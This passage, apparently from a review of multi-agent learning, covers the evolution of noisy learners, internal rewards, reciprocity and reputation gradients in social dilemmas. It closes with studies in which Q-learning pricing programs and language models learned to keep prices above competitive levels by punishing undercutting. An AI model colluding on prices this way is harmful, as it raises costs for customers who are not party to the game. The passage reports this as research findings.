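At β = 0 the player picks either action with equal probability, and at very high β always picks the better one. Couto and colleagues let β evolve in a large population, starting from zero.

In most Prisoner's Dilemmas β rose without limit, and average payoffs fell. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, defecting gains 1 whatever the co-player does, so a learner cooperates a fraction 1/(1 + e^β) of the time, which is 50% at β = 0, 12% at β = 2 and less than 1% at β = 5. Its cooperation has no effect on the co-player's choice, so each mistaken act of cooperation only lowers its payoff, and selection removes such mistakes.

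The exceptions are Prisoner's Dilemmas where a player gains much less by exploiting a cooperator than it loses by cooperating with a defector. In those games, a player's cooperation makes its co-player more likely to cooperate, so β can settle at a finite value and some cooperation survives.

In Chicken, noise helps for a different reason. In one example, two drivers who both swerve get 1 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5, and a crash gives both 0. Suppose a noisy driver (β = 2) is swerving while the other goes straight, and gets a chance to reconsider. Going straight would lower its payoff by only 0.1, so it switches with probability 0.45. The other driver, with β = 16, now faces a crash and usually swerves. The noisy driver then gets 1.5 and switches back with probability only 0.27. It therefore spends more time in the position it prefers and earns more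 than its more precise co-player. In this game β stopped rising at 5.58.

In a Stag Hunt example, the population split into one group that chose almost at random and another that closely followed its payoffs. The players ended up better off, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Selection among learning rules can therefore make everyone worse off, even though McAvoy and colleagues found that it helped cooperation in a similar dilemma. Selection acts on different traits in the two models. In Couto and colleagues' work, all players pursue their own payoff and differ only in how accurately they do so, and in the main model none can respond to a co-player's last move. When players instead chose between tit-for-tat and always defecting, all three patterns appeared (β rising without limit, settling or splitting), depending on how players discounted later rounds.

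### Whether cooperation itself becomes rewarding

A Reciprocator trains on the game's reward plus another that its designers added. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2017) examines which internal rewards would evolve if only the game's payoffs determined reproduction. Each individual inherits four internal rewards, one for each outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma round, and learns by repeating actions that led to outcomes with positive rewards. Because the learning rate falls over time, the early rounds largely determine which outcome a pair settles on. A pair can settle on an outcome only if both players find it rewarding.

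Dridi and Akçay first compared four types of individual mathematically. "Other-regarding" individuals find it rewarding to cooperate, even when the partner defects. Each of the other three types could invade a population of them. "Selfish" individuals find it rewarding to defect, whatever the partner does. "Realistic" individuals have rewards with the same signs as the real payoffs, so they like mutual cooperation and dislike being exploited. A realistic individual learns to defect against a selfish one, and both get 0, the same payoff that selfish individuals get from each other. But two realistic individuals sometimes settle on mutual cooperation, so realistic individuals can invade a selfish population. The fourth type, "manipulators", finds an outcome rewarding only if the partner cooperates, and it can be evolutionarily stable under some conditions.

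All four numbers then evolved freely in simulated populations of 2,000, with 150 rounds per pair. When the ratio of benefit to cost was low, the most successful individuals resembled the realistic type. At higher ratios, other types that found mutual cooperation rewarding spread, and cooperation became more common. Selfish rewards never disappeared, and they dominated the population roughly 15–20% of the time at every ratio. Shortening the game to 50 rounds changed little, but at 10 rounds selfish rewards were the most common type throughout. A conditional cooperator needs time to discover that its partner defects, while a selfish individual quickly learns to defect with anyone.

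In this model, evolution favours learners that find mutual cooperation rewarding and dislike being exploited over learners that find the act of helping rewarding. The Reciprocator's bonus is of the first kind because it rewards returning help, not helping in general. This supports the Reciprocator's design only indirectly, because the model's learners have a single probability of cooperating and cannot respond to a partner's last move.

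### Slow learners can keep reciprocity alive

Pairs of naive learners usually drift into mutual defection, but Wolfe and Plotkin found in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (October 2026) that a large population of them can escape it. They simulated 2,500 learners that each play everyone in the population and then take a gradient step towards a higher average payoff. Each learner cooperates with probability p after its co-player cooperated and with probability q after its co-player defected, and both probabilities start at random values. Cooperating costs c = 0.5 and gives the co-player b = 1.

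When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When each had its own fixed rate, drawn between 0.01 and 0.39, the population moved to generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Payoffs rose from nearly zero to almost 0.5 per round, close to the maximum.

As with naive learners in pairs, cooperating benefits a learner only if co-players reciprocate strongly enough. Here, p − q must exceed c/b, which is 1/2. Because p − q averages zero among random strategies, every learner initially reduces both p and q. Fast learners are soon always defecting. Slow learners have barely changed by then, and against a population of defectors the gradient lowers their q far faster than their p. They stop cooperating after defection but still return cooperation, which brings them close to tit-for-tat. If enough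 of them remain, cooperating becomes beneficial again and the fast learners return to it.

In 500 simulations per condition, Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat. Populations with varied learning rates always recovered, and those with a single rate never did. With 1,000 learners, the conditions almost completely determined the outcome, but with 10 learners, only some populations reached cooperation. Small random errors in the updates could substitute for varied learning rates in a large population, but not in an isolated pair.

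Learning rates are fixed in this model, so it does not show whether selection would preserve the mix of fast and slow learners that cooperation depends on. If fast learners earned more and spread, the slow learners that sustain reciprocity would become rare. The model also gives each learner its exact gradient against the whole population, which a real agent would have to estimate from the partners it met.

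### Help and harm in a group

Those 2,500 learners still play in pairs, so each can tell who defected and direct its response at that player. When many agents play at once, an agent has to work out whose actions helped it, which depends on what everyone else did. In the three-agent Escape Room game, two agents must pull the lever for the third to collect 10. If either had not pulled, the door would have stayed shut, so simply comparing the outcome with and without each agent's pull credits each of them with the full 10. If three agents had pulled when two were enough, the same comparison would credit none of them, because the door would still have opened if any one of them had not pulled.

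Repaying harm is even harder. In the five-player public goods game described earlier, a player that stops contributing gains 0.4, and each of the others loses 0.6. If another player punishes the defector by withholding its own contribution for a round, the defector loses 0.6, which more than cancels its gain, but so does each of the three bystanders. Three-quarters of the harm from the punishment therefore falls on players who did nothing wrong. If the bystanders also reciprocate, they may withhold in turn. They can't easily tell the punisher from another defector, because it also gains 0.4 by withholding. McAvoy and colleagues likewise point out that players in a group can punish only collectively, and that each has less influence on the others than it would in a pair.

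A fine aimed only at the defector spares the bystanders, but imposing it lowers the punisher's own payoff. Suppose the punisher loses 1 and the fine makes the defector contribute for the next ten rounds. Each of the other four players gains 6 from those contributions, but the punisher's net gain is only 5. Each of them would rather someone else imposed the fine, and if they all wait, nobody does. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. If the fine worked for only one round, the punisher would gain 0.6 and lose 1, so punishing would leave them worse off even if nobody else were willing to do it.

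Reputation can return some of the benefit of a reward to the player who gives it, because others have a reason to cooperate with someone known to reward cooperation. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, Pal and Hilbe (2022) modelled players who could reward either cooperative or antisocial behaviour and became known for what they rewarded. Selection favoured cooperation together with rewarding it, and they reached similar conclusions for larger groups. This result applies to rewards and does not settle who would pay for fines.

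Some strategic effects of learning remain in groups of three. Couto and colleagues repeated their analysis for three-player public goods games and found that, depending on how contributions turned into benefits, β again rose without limit or settled at a finite value, or the population split. Three players is still a small group, though, and Couto and colleagues expected the advantage of noise to be strongest in pairs.

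### Tracing an action through reputations

If agents rate each other in public, an agent can gain from helping someone it will never meet again, because the next partner sees the rating. This is hard for a learner to discover because the reward comes late, from a different agent, and only after other ratings have changed too. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem.

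In their game, a donor meets a recipient, sees the recipient's reputation and gives an amount between 0 and 1. The gift costs the donor c per unit and brings the recipient b per unit. The recipient then rates the donor, also between 0 and 1, and the rating becomes part of the donor's reputation. For the simplest path, the later benefit of giving slightly more is

b × (change in the rating) × (resulting change in reputation) × (resulting change in the next donor's gift)

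where each change is measured per unit of the one before it. An agent gains by giving more when the sum of such benefits over all paths exceeds c.

There are many paths, because a donor's reputation also affects how others treat third parties and how they rate them. Write dsⱼ/dsᵢ for the total effect of agent i's reputation on agent j's. It satisfies

dsⱼ/dsᵢ = ∂sⱼ/∂sᵢ + Σₖ (∂sⱼ/∂sₖ) · (dsₖ/dsᵢ)

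The first term is the direct effect, and the sum adds every path whose last step runs through some third agent k. Standard software for training neural networks computes the sum in a single backward pass over a simulated episode. The agent doesn't know the others' policies, so it fits a small network to each one's public gifts and ratings and uses these networks to simulate the episode. It uses the resulting gradient to improve how much it gives and how it rates others, with no bonus on top of the game's rewards.

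The best-known result comes from a test Lin and colleagues designed with one learner and two fixed co-players. One co-player never gives anything, and the other gives more when both its own reputation and the recipient's are high, so the learner has to protect its own reputation and also give that second co-player a good one. In 20 runs, the learner reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, learning each time to give selectively and to rate generous donors higher. Three standard methods that learn from sampled rewards reached between 69% and 80%, and their gifts and ratings hardly varied with the situation.

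Lin and colleagues also used co-players that follow one of two established social norms. Under both norms, an agent earns approval for helping someone in good standing and disapproval for refusing to. It also earns approval for refusing to help someone in bad standing, so it can punish them without damaging its own reputation. Helping someone in bad standing earns approval under Simple Standing but disapproval under Stern Judging. The table shows earnings as a share of the benchmark when the learner trained both its gifts and its ratings.

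| Fixed co-players | Reciprocity Gradient | Methods that learn from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built cooperator and a defector | 99% | 69–80% |
| Two that follow Simple Standing | 93% | 6–12% |
| Two that follow Stern Judging | 81% | 7–26% |
| Cooperator that responds only to its own reputation, and a defector | 104% | 83–106% |

With Stern Judging, the learner's share fell to 73% when all reputations started at random. Against both norms it ended up cooperating almost regardless of reputation, so these high scores don't show that it learned to tell good partners from bad ones. The large gaps in the two middle rows also overstate the method's advantage, because the other methods trained for only 15 iterations there, compared with 125 in the first row.

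The last row shows that a learner can score above the benchmark. The benchmark is what the learner earns when it and the cooperator give each other the full amount and neither the learner nor the defector gives the other anything. With b = 10 and c = 1, that is 2.25 per interaction. A learner that gave nothing but still received the cooperator's full gifts would earn 2.5. Lin and colleagues describe the policy that scored 104% as constant cooperation, but full gifts to both co-players would earn at most 2.0, or 89% of the benchmark, so the learner must have given little. This cooperator responds only to praise, which the learner can give without losing any reward.

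A self-interested learner thus cooperates when its co-players' rules make cooperation profitable and exploits those players otherwise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version of the game, the learner likewise exploited Stern Judging players that were in good standing.

The experiments also kept the co-players' norms fixed, so they don't show that a norm would survive if everyone could change how they give and rate. Earlier evolutionary work found both norms stable when all observers agree on each reputation, but Lin and colleagues note that such norms can become unstable when observers hold private and conflicting opinions. The results don't explain how a norm would arise, either. In earlier work that Lin and colleagues describe, Q-learners with public reputations developed cooperation only when researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra internal reward.

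Part of the 99% came from meeting the same partners repeatedly. When each agent gave to each other agent only once per episode, leaving reputation as the only way to influence later treatment, the learner's share fell to 79%. It still gave selectively, but its ratings became constant. Larger populations also weaken the influence of ratings, because a learner among N agents supplies only one of the N − 1 opinions that make up a co-player's reputation. In a harder test of ratings alone, with half the co-players cooperative, earnings fell from 1.20 with three agents to between 0.58 and 0.96 with larger populations.

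### Pricing algorithms that punish undercutting

Social welfare in these games includes only the players' rewards. Two shops that compete on price, for example, face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. If the shops cooperate, their customers, who are not players, pay higher prices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. To test whether reciprocity kept prices high, or whether the programs had simply failed to discover that undercutting was profitable, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival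 cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level. This pattern of temporary punishment and forgiveness, which amTFT's designers built in by hand, generally made undercutting unprofitable. The extra profit shrank as more sellers joined the market, but it did not disappear.

Evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used changes in pricing patterns to infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This fits programs learning to respond to each other, although margins do not show whether the stations punished undercutting. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models in a simulated market also set prices above the competitive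 level, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high.
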